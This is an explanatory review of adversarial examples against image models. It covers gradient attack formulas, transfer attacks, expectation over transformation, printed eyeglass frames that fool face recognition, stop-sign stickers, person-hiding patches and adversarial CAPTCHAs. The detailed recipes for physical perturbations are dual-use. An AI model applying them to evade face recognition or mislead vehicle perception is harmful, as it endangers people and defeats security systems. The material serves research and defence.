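# Adversarial examples in the physical world and in CAPTCHAs

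## Adversarial examples and what changes outside the laboratory

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be faint noise spread over a photograph, a printed pattern, a beam of light or a sound. In an example from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the image classifier VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. After an alteration that changes no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it.

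A demonstration of this kind feeds the altered file straight into the model. Outside the laboratory, the input usually goes through other steps first. A camera captures the image of a sticker on a road sign through a lens and a sensor, and a website may compress or resize an uploaded picture before a model processes it. The problem arises in two otherwise dissimilar settings. One is the physical world, where people present altered objects, clothing, light and sound to cameras and microphones. The other is the CAPTCHA, an automatic test that people should pass easily and programs should fail, such as a row of distorted letters on a sign-up page. There the website itself may add a perturbation to mislead solvers, the programs that try to answer the test.

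*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that changes people could hardly see made the network AlexNet label ordinary photographs as ostriches. The same altered images often misled networks trained separately on other data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a much faster method of producing such images. Spammers had by then been disguising emails to get past filters for decades, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out.

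### Computing a perturbation

Take an image x, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f, and a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces this label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised the weighted sum c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label l. They varied the weight c until the model assigned x + r the label l. On handwritten digits, the resulting perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable for people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

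Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed a budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may move, and asked how to do the greatest damage within it. Their answer is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ, which takes only one backward pass through the network to compute, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

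"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects of changing them all add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which people can still read easily, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network.

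One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

α is the step size, smaller than ε. Π is the projection: whenever a value has strayed further than ε from the original image, it goes back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried both methods on a network that they had trained specifically to resist them. It classified 87.3% of unaltered small photographs correctly. One step of the fast method cut this to 56.1%, seven steps of projected gradient descent to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The budget was the same throughout, so a test that stops after one step overstates how well a model resists.

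The method is still in everyday use. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) applies it to models that read a screenshot and return the coordinates of a click. Its experiments also show the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, here a click outside the correct button or field, while a targeted attack needs a particular error, here a click inside an area the attacker chose. A targeted attack replaces the correct label in the formula with the desired one and subtracts the step instead of adding it, since the attacker now wants the loss to fall.

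Targeted errors are harder to produce. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, untargeted attacks succeeded in 75.07% of trials on one model and 72.93% on another, while targeted attacks succeeded in 44.86% and 62.67%, where each trial was one task on one screenshot. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because an answer with no usable coordinates counted as a success for untargeted attacks but a failure for targeted ones, and the targeted runs used 896 of the 1,272 tasks.

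### What the attacker knows

All of these formulas need the gradient, and the gradient needs the model's parameters. Researchers call this white-box access. In the black-box case the attacker has no view of the parameters and at most can submit inputs and look at the outputs. (Some writers add a grey box for partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture alone.)

A black-box attacker can change a few pixels at a time, query the model, and keep each change that raises the model's confidence in the desired answer. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that this is practical because commercial vision services often return confidence scores, though a sudden burst of queries can give the attacker away.

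An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target, which is called transfer. A model trained to stand in for the unknown target is a substitute model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained substitutes with only 800 queries to the target. Amazon's machine-learning service then misclassified 96.19% of their adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. These rates are high, but they are ten years old, and transfer varies widely between models. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, one model's adversarial examples caused error rates from 2% to 87.1% in another, depending on the pair.

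The success of an attack computed on a substitute network seems to depend heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. The resistant network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step perturbations computed on the network itself, and 64.2% against those computed on a separately trained copy. When the substitute had the same architecture but ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the figure for clean images.

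### From perturbation to decision

In the attacks described so far, the model receives exactly the numbers that the attacker computed. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a deployed classifier has a sensor and a preprocessing module in front of the model, and an attack's robustness depends on which of these parts the attacker can reach. It makes sense to add the altered object or file to the start of this sequence and the larger system that acts on the model's output to the end. The attack's effect can disappear at any of these stages.

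Part of the perturbation may be lost before the attacker uses the input. An ordinary image file stores 8 bits per value and drops anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a very small perturbation can vanish when the attacker saves the image. Printing adds more errors. *AdvScene* (2026) lists printing artefacts, viewpoint, lighting, distance and sensing noise as the variation that a physical attack has to withstand.

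*ISPCloak* (2026) describes how a camera forms an image. Light striking the sensor produces a raw signal with two kinds of random noise, one that depends on brightness and one that does not. The camera's image processor then turns this signal into a colour picture through a long series of strongly non-linear operations. A perturbation of one or two brightness levels is unlikely to survive this process intact. Attackers can plan for this, most commonly by expectation over transformation, which means optimising a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions. Some have designed patterns that one particular camera's processing amplifies.

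Preprocessing is anything software does to a picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression, for example, discards detail that people do not notice. Faint adversarial noise is that kind of detail, so *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed compression as a defence. Panebianco and colleagues tested four query-based attacks that made a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs. They used a strict standard, counting an altered image as surviving JPEG compression only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer fell by less than 0.05. Only 1.33% to 18.67% of the images survived, depending on the attack. For the most durable attack, confidence fell by less than 0.3 in 89.33% of images.

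In face recognition, a separate program must first find and crop the face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the recognition model fixed, gave the attacker full access to it, and changed only the face detector. This cut the attack success rate (the share of altered photographs that the system failed to match to the person) by up to 78%. Changing how the image was shrunk made little difference. When they computed the perturbation over several detectors and resizing methods at once, the success rate recovered by up to 27%.

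*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), however, reports that many earlier experiments skipped the target's usual resizing and cropping, and that restoring these steps raised the average accuracy of the attacked models only from 86.16% to 87.79%. But the attack was weak to begin with, and the gain amounts to about 12% fewer errors. Routine resizing probably weakens a perturbation slightly, whereas a different crop can ruin it by shifting and rescaling the whole face.

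Resizing can even help the attacker. Many classifiers accept only images of 224 by 224 pixels, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains how an attacker can prepare a large picture that looks like one thing at full size and another after the software shrinks it.

If a perturbation reaches a model close enough to the one the attacker used, the model gives a wrong output, but whether this causes harm depends on the system around it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that studies of existing attacks on object detection in driving had measured the effect on the AI component alone, never on the complete driving system. The stop-sign attacks were designed with an unrealistic distribution of sign sizes in the camera image and left out the behaviour of the vehicle and its driving software. An attack that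 corrected both flaws increased the rate of traffic violations by around 70%.

Ran and Zhao found something similar with clicks. Optimising for where the click would land, rather than for the text of the coordinates, raised targeted success by 31.73 and 47.06 percentage points over the best earlier method. An attacker who ignores how a model's output becomes an action can succeed much less often, and a researcher who ignores it can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Gilmer and colleagues give reasons to worry less about adversarial stop signs. Cars must cope anyway with signs that have blown over or were never put up, and a vandal can knock a sign down without knowing any machine learning.

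### What people must see, and what they must not

Under the definition, people must still read the input correctly. Depending on the case, this means either that they must not notice anything wrong, or only that they must be able to make out the content, even if they notice the change.

Physical attacks often face the stricter demand of not arousing bystanders' suspicion. Somebody trying to get past a face-recognition camera with guards beside it cannot wear a mask. But the guards have no original face to compare with, so an ordinary-looking disguise will do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between inputs that nobody can tell from the original and inputs that merely look unsuspicious. In 2018 they looked for a real product where an attack would strictly require an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing case. When there is no onlooker, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen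 phone, the input does not even have to look unsuspicious.

They illustrate the looser demand with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright check. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers will put up with it as long as they can follow the fight.

The budget ε is a poor measure of either demand. People barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images that shift is a large change by any pixel-by-pixel measure. Panebianco and colleagues therefore showed their images to 127 people instead of relying on such measures.

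A CAPTCHA image must be legible to people, but its noise can be visible, so the designer can use a much stronger perturbation than an attacker who must avoid notice. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, relay the argument that changes people can tolerate work better here than changes they cannot see, because strong perturbations are easier to find and harder to remove.

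### The reversal of roles in a CAPTCHA

In an attack on a car or a face-recognition gate, the model belongs to the victim, whereas a website that uses adversarial examples in its CAPTCHAs is targeting a model that an abuser uses to solve them. The website succeeds if the solver gives any wrong answer. A model that resists perturbations therefore protects the car's passengers but helps abusers pass the website's test.

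Adversarial examples appeal to websites because the older defense, distorting the text, makes CAPTCHAs harder for people as well as programs. Xu and colleagues cite a 2014 Google experiment in which people read the most distorted texts with 33% accuracy and an AI system read them with 99.8% accuracy. A perturbation aimed at the model's weaknesses might stop the program without making the text harder for people to read.

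But the reversal also changes who controls the image on its way to the model. Someone who puts an adversarial sticker on a sign needs it to work when seen through a camera, though the camera's owner usually has no idea that it is there. A website controls its image file completely and does not have to account for a printer or lens. Once the file arrives, however, the abuser controls every later step and has good reason to suspect a perturbation. He can compress, blur or resize the image, or give it to another model. The website does not know which solver it faces, so it normally has to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it also working against the actual solver.

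The website also has to move first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that whoever commits to a fixed way of producing inputs is at a disadvantage, because the other side can collect samples and train on them. They had in mind attackers who go first, but with CAPTCHAs the website goes first and provides a sample with every test. Xu and colleagues describe how an abuser can gather such images into a library and train a solver on it. To counter attempts to remove the perturbation, designers have developed immutable adversarial noise, which is intended to keep its effect after such attempts. Tests can cover only particular removal methods, so they cannot establish that the noise is immutable.

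## How a perturbation survives printing, cameras and movement

An attacker who follows a model's gradient tunes a perturbation to one exact grid of pixel values. Printing the picture and photographing the print gives the model a different grid, because the camera angle shifts the image, the lighting changes its colours, and the lens blurs neighbouring pixels together. The gradient can point in other directions at this new grid, so changes that combined to mislead the model may cancel out or even help it find the correct label.

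Coarse patterns survive distance and blur better than fine ones. Suppose four neighbouring pixels carry the changes +8, −8, +8 and −8, and the camera is so far back that each pixel of the photograph covers two pixels of the print. Each pair averages to zero, and the perturbation disappears. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 would have come through as +8 and −8. Blur has much the same effect because it also mixes neighbouring pixels. However, an attacker who lets the optimisation set every pixel freely tends to get a fine pattern.

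Printing also adds errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face-recognition networks by editing image files, changing pixels on the face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9 levels, about thirteen times as much.

### The first printed examples

By that arithmetic, a faint perturbation should rarely survive an office printer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested somewhat stronger ones in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) and found that many survived. They had full access to the classifier they attacked, Inception v3, and computed perturbations for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. They made no allowance for the printer or the camera when computing the perturbations.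 They printed altered and unaltered pictures on the same sheets, then photographed the sheets in ordinary indoor light with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Software used QR codes in the corners to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures at their original size.

They compared three methods. The fast gradient sign method took a single step. The second method took many small steps and was essentially the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues later used. The third also took many steps, but towards the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so the model might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

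Accuracy alone is a muddy measure here, because the model also misreads some unaltered pictures once they have been through the printer. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined a destruction rate. They took the pictures that the model labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, and counted the share that it labelled correctly again in the photograph. With a budget of 16/255 and 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, they measured the following:

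| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the methods. The third method had caused almost every altered file to be mislabelled, but nearly three quarters of those successes were lost in the photographs, compared with one in eight for the crude single-step method. Fainter perturbations survived less often, and at 2/255 even the single-step method lost 61.1% of its successes.

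Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step methods fit the pixels to each other so finely that the effect depends on their exact values. Another of their experiments supports this. When they selected only pictures whose altered files the model got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the single-step method but rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-label method. A model's confidence in its mistake on the file is evidently a poor guide to whether the perturbation will survive printing.

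They also applied simple changes to the files one at a time, using 1,000 pictures. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the first two methods and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of those from the many-step methods. Losing fine detail seems to destroy far more adversarial examples than a change of light does, at least within the range they tried.

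The same prints fooled a phone app that ran a different model, though Kurakin and colleagues only demonstrated this and gave no success rate. The experiment's main weakness is the camera position. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance and angle. Other researchers had found that small changes of viewpoint often made ordinary adversarial examples fail, which suggested that real systems might not be at much risk.

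### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this doubt by putting the changes of view into the calculation. Let t stand for one transformation of the picture, for instance a rotation by ten degrees with slightly dimmer light, and let T be the distribution from which such transformations come. When the attacker presents the altered picture x′, the model receives t(x′). An ordinary targeted attack makes the wrong label l as probable as possible for x′ itself. Expectation over transformation makes it as probable as possible on average over T:

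maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E means the average over transformations drawn from T. The distance d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation, and the weight λ sets how much this difference counts. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

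Nobody can compute this average exactly, since there are infinitely many views. But T does not depend on x′, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a random sample of views gives an estimate of it:

∇ E_{t∼T} [log P(l | t(x′))] = E_{t∼T} [∇ log P(l | t(x′))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ log P(l | tᵢ(x′))

At each step the attacker draws n new transformations, applies them to x′, runs the model on the results and averages the n gradients. The attacker handles the distance term the same way, then moves x′ a little in the averaged direction.

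This requires carrying each gradient back through its transformation. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues used transformations of the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A turns, scales or shifts the picture and b changes its brightness. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x′ is Aᵀ times the gradient with respect to the transformed picture. Multiplying by Aᵀ assigns the effect of each pixel in the transformed picture to the pixels of x′ that produced it.

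A two-pixel picture shows the effect of averaging gradients across views. In view A, the gradient of the correct label's score is (3, 2), so raising the first pixel by 1 adds 3 to the score and raising the second by 1 adds 2. In view B, the gradient is (−3, 2). The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by at most 1. If the attacker considers only view A, the best change is (−1, −1), which lowers the score by 5 in A but raises it by 3 − 2 = 1 in B. If the attacker uses the average of the two gradients, (0, 2), the change is (0, −1), which lowers the score by 2 in both views.

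Averaged over the two views, either change lowers the score by 2, so what the attacker gains is reliability. Suppose that the model switches to another label once the score has dropped by 1.5. The change tuned to A then works in one view and the averaged change in both. If the switch takes a drop of 4, the averaged change works in neither view, while the one tuned to A still works in A. Robustness is bought with strength in any single view. (The logarithm in the full objective also favours reliability, because a view in which the wrong label is very improbable costs far more than an already successful view can gain.)

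An attacker can recover some of this strength by using a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation must be larger to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to survive only rotations of up to 30 degrees. But no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### The 3D-printed turtle

For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues altered the texture (the colours on the surface) and treated rendering the object from a random position as the transformation. Once the position is fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the formula above still applies. They averaged over 40 views at each step and, because rendering is slow, reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step.

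They first tested flat pictures on a computer, again against Inception v3. They altered each of 1,000 pictures to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label, then checked each one under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and scaling to between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original size. On average, the model gave the intended wrong label in 96.4% of views. The average was 83.4% for 200 combinations of a simulated solid object and a wrong label, though the rate was much lower for some combinations.

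Then they printed two of the objects in colour, a turtle meant to be labelled a rifle and a baseball meant to be labelled an espresso. They widened the range of transformations to include light from half to double the normal strength and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and recognised a baseball in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the intended one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The model labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

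The turtle showed that a physical object can mislead a classifier from nearly every side, which earlier results had left in doubt. It is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed elsewhere, because the experiments used only two objects and one classifier, to which the attacker had full access, and varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The method offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, but it defeats some defences that randomly transform each picture before classifying it, since the attacker can include the defender's transformations in T.

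### Colours a printer can produce

Averaging over views mostly deals with the camera. Sharif and colleagues had already written two terms into their objective with the printer in mind. They wanted a person to pass as somebody else in front of a face-recognition network by wearing printed eyeglass frames. In place of simulated views they used a set X of real photographs of the wearer and looked for one perturbation r that worked on all of them. During the optimisation they also moved the frames at random by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, as real glasses slip on the nose. Their full objective was:

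minimise over r: Σ_{x∈X} loss(f(x + r), l) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The weights κ₁ and κ₂ set how much the two added terms count. TV, the total variation, measures how rough the pattern is by comparing every pixel with two of its neighbours:

TV(r) = Σᵢⱼ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

For a row of changes +8, −8, +8, −8, the term is 48, the sum of three jumps of 16. For +8, +8, −8, −8, it is only 16. The term therefore steers the optimisation towards smooth patches of colour, which a camera can pick up and which also look more natural.

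NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour p̂, and a list P of colours that the printer can produce, it is a product of distances:

NPS(p̂) = ∏_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

If p̂ matches any colour on the list, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. A pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. To make the list, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all possible colours, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. The printer also distorted colours within its range, so they recorded what it printed for each requested colour, then requested the one whose printed result was closest to the colour they wanted. Athalye and colleagues avoided such a list by including colour errors among the transformations. This also works when the errors differ between prints.

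Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The networks failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of photographs, depending on the person and the network, although one researcher needed larger frames on one of the two networks. Impersonating a particular person worked less reliably. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, while a colleague passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. When the system required a confidence of at least 85%, these rates fell to 48.48% and zero.

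### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign is harder to attack than a face at a fixed distance, because a car sees it from far away and then from close by. The attacker also has no control over what stands behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a method for this case that they called Robust Physical Perturbations. It combines an average over views with the printability score and adds a mask:

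minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{xᵢ∼X} [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), l) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and J is the loss for the wrong label l. The mask M is one where a sticker may go and zero everywhere else, which keeps the perturbation off the background. X is a set of pictures of the sign, made up of computer-generated variations and real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The researchers included real photographs because they suspected that simulation alone would miss some physical effects. The function Tᵢ fits the sticker to the sign in picture i, so if the sign is tilted, the sticker is tilted in the same way.

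They placed the mask in two stages. First they allowed changes anywhere on the sign but penalised the sum of their absolute sizes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in a few places where it has the most effect. Then they put the mask over these places and optimised again. They shaped the mask like graffiti so that passers-by would not find it suspicious.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one trained mainly on German signs. In the stationary tests, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A few black and white stickers on the sign made the first classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 66.67% of cases. Black and white stickers made the second classifier label the sign "Speed Limit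 80" from 80% of the positions. The researchers counted a trial only if the classifier had labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position.

For the field test, Eykholt and colleagues fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it along a straight road, starting about 250 feet away and travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. They then classified every tenth frame. The stickers led to the intended wrong label in 84.8% of these frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. The researchers assumed that a car would decide by majority vote over several frames, and at these rates the wrong label would win.

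The results are impressive, but some of the margins are thin. From 5 feet away and an angle of 15 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30, so a slightly different photograph could have reversed the outcome. The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, just as they had for the pictures used in the optimisation, whereas a working car has to find the sign first. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, and a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%. They did not test the attack without access to the model.

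### A patch for any scene

The turtle and the stop sign were each altered for one particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that an attacker could put down next to anything. An adversarial patch is a visible, confined pattern that causes errors when somebody places it in a scene. They gave up the limit on how far a pixel may change and averaged over backgrounds and positions as well as views:

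maximise over p: E_{x∼X, t∼T, s∼S} [ log P(l | A(p, x, s, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or change of size, to the patch p and pastes the result into picture x at the spot s. Because x changes throughout the optimisation, the patch's effect cannot depend on what surrounds it. An attacker does not need to know anything about the scene in advance and can post the finished patch online for others to print.

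In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker, or patch, on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They explain that a training photograph may show many things but has only one label, so the network learns to detect the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. In their digital tests, the patch worked much better than a same-sized photograph of a real toaster. They expected the effect to be more limited on an object detector, a model that finds and labels each object in a scene separately, because it would probably label the patch as a toaster without changing how it labelled the other objects.

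Brown and colleagues computed that sticker using five networks at once, including VGG16, so the demonstration was white-box. When they tried the sticker on a phone app with an unknown model, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. They thought this might be partly because their calculation had no term for printable colours. They also advised keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

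### Newer work: real photographs and clusters of pixels

Researchers still build on these experiments, which date from 2016 and 2017. The main change since then is in how they deal with effects that simulated transformations reproduce badly.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returns to the set-up of Kurakin and colleagues, with six ImageNet pictures and 113 photographs from an iPhone 13 Pro. It identifies distortion by the printer as the main obstacle, and so includes the real printer and camera in the calculation. The loss is computed from the model's output on the photograph, and a straight-through estimator passes the gradient back to the file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. With perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255, this often reduced the model's accuracy on the photographs to zero. The same perturbations worked poorly when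 fed to the model as files, the same trade-off as in the two-pixel example. With only six pictures the result is tentative, but faint printed perturbations seem more feasible than the 2016 experiments suggested.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, address the effect of distance on adversarial patches. Expectation over transformation can include random changes of size, but the optimisation can still create fine detail that averages away at a distance. Their method removes such detail from the start by dividing the patch into clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and giving every pixel the average colour of its cluster. An existing algorithm called SLIC forms the clusters by comparing two position values and three colour values for each pixel.

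Earlier researchers had fixed the clusters once, before optimising. Bagley and colleagues form them anew during the optimisation, so their boundaries can move to wherever they make the patch more effective. For this they needed to know how the clustered patch Ĉ changes when the underlying pixels C change. Treating the membership of each cluster as fixed for the length of one step, they derived

∂Ĉ/∂C = A Γ Aᵀ

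where the matrix A records which pixel belongs to which cluster and Γ divides by the number of pixels in each. In effect, every pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster. If two pixels form a cluster and have the gradients 5 and −3, both receive 1. Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over views, and this method also averages it over neighbouring pixels, much as a distant camera would.

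They optimised the patches to hide people from the detector YOLOv2, using random rotation, scaling, light and noise, and a smoothness term. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. They counted the detector's own findings on the clean pictures as correct, so the starting value was 100%. A patch of random pixels lowered it to 92.23%, a well-known patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 lowered it to 24.97%, and two of the new patches lowered it to 22.23% and 16.28%. Clustering a patch only after the optimisation gave 30.64%, so clustering during the optimisation worked better. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were too coarse to work well, and adding clusters above that number did not improve them further.

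The new patches improve on the 2019 patch, but not consistently. On seven detectors not used in the optimisation, both new patches usually did slightly better than the old one, but on YOLOv5s the old patch was stronger, at 33.25% against 37.73% and 44.20% for the new ones. Bagley and colleagues generated patches with many different settings, so some of the improvement may come from having more candidates to choose from.

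For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues held a screen showing the patch in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities. This let them compare patches in exactly the same position and light, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. At most distances and angles, the new patches made the detector less confident that it saw a person, though the results fluctuated from one distance to the next. Because the patches were shown on a screen, the test gives some evidence about the effect of rescaling but little about the effect of printing. When real people held the patches and moved, both the old and new types worked only some of the time. The team also ran physical tests against detectors not used in the optimisation, but found the results too poor to report.

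## Keeping people from noticing

Coarse, strong patterns survive a camera best, but they are also the easiest for people to notice. An attacker who edits image files can avoid this conflict by keeping every change within the budget ε. On a physical object, a pattern within that limit may not work, and passers-by may still notice it. Attackers have therefore tried patterns that people see but don't find suspicious, and signals that a sensor records but people cannot perceive.

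### Why a pixel budget says little about objects

The budget ε belongs to a family of measures called pixel p-norms. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the changes to the individual pixel values, then

‖r‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change, which ε limits. The formula doesn't account for where the changes are or what they do to the picture. In a white picture of 10,000 pixels, darkening every pixel by 2 brightness levels gives a Euclidean length of 200, and so does darkening a single pixel by 200 levels. Hardly anybody would see the first change, but the second leaves a dark dot.

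A limit on the largest change would tell these two apart, but it still overrates harmless changes such as the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier. Pixel norms can also underrate changes that matter. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the norm of the change is small.

Researchers adopted pixel norms largely out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. It also tested people's judgements and cautioned against both pixel norms and structural similarity, a measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed structural similarity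 among the usual measures of imperceptibility.

Asking people is more reliable. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch designed to be hard to see. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of image files, one altered and one unaltered. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs with the new patch and in 94.5% of pairs with a comparison patch.

Changes to physical objects are harder to hide. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) calls faint noise impractical because distance wipes it out, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) says that strong physical attacks need large changes that look unrealistic. A faint print can work if the attacker includes the real camera in the calculation, but attackers rarely have the victim's camera to practise with. A visible pattern may still be enough if it does not look out of place, as with the guards beside a face-recognition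 camera.

### Patterns that pass as decoration or wear

Many researchers have claimed that their patterns look natural without testing the claim. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks. Twenty of the papers stressed that the attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of these reported no experiment to support the claim and only 5 had tested it on people.

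Li and colleagues then used the driving simulator CARLA to render unaltered cars and cars with the patterns of five published attacks. They had 126 people look at images for 2.5 seconds each and rate how natural they looked on a five-point scale. Unaltered cars scored 3.93 on average, and the best attack scored 2.77. Neither of the two attacks that had been presented as especially natural scored highest among the five.

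Distance, light and viewing angle changed the ratings by up to 34.73%, and patterns looked more natural from farther away. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from 10 metres away. A researcher who shows people only one view can therefore unintentionally make an attack seem more natural than it would from other views.

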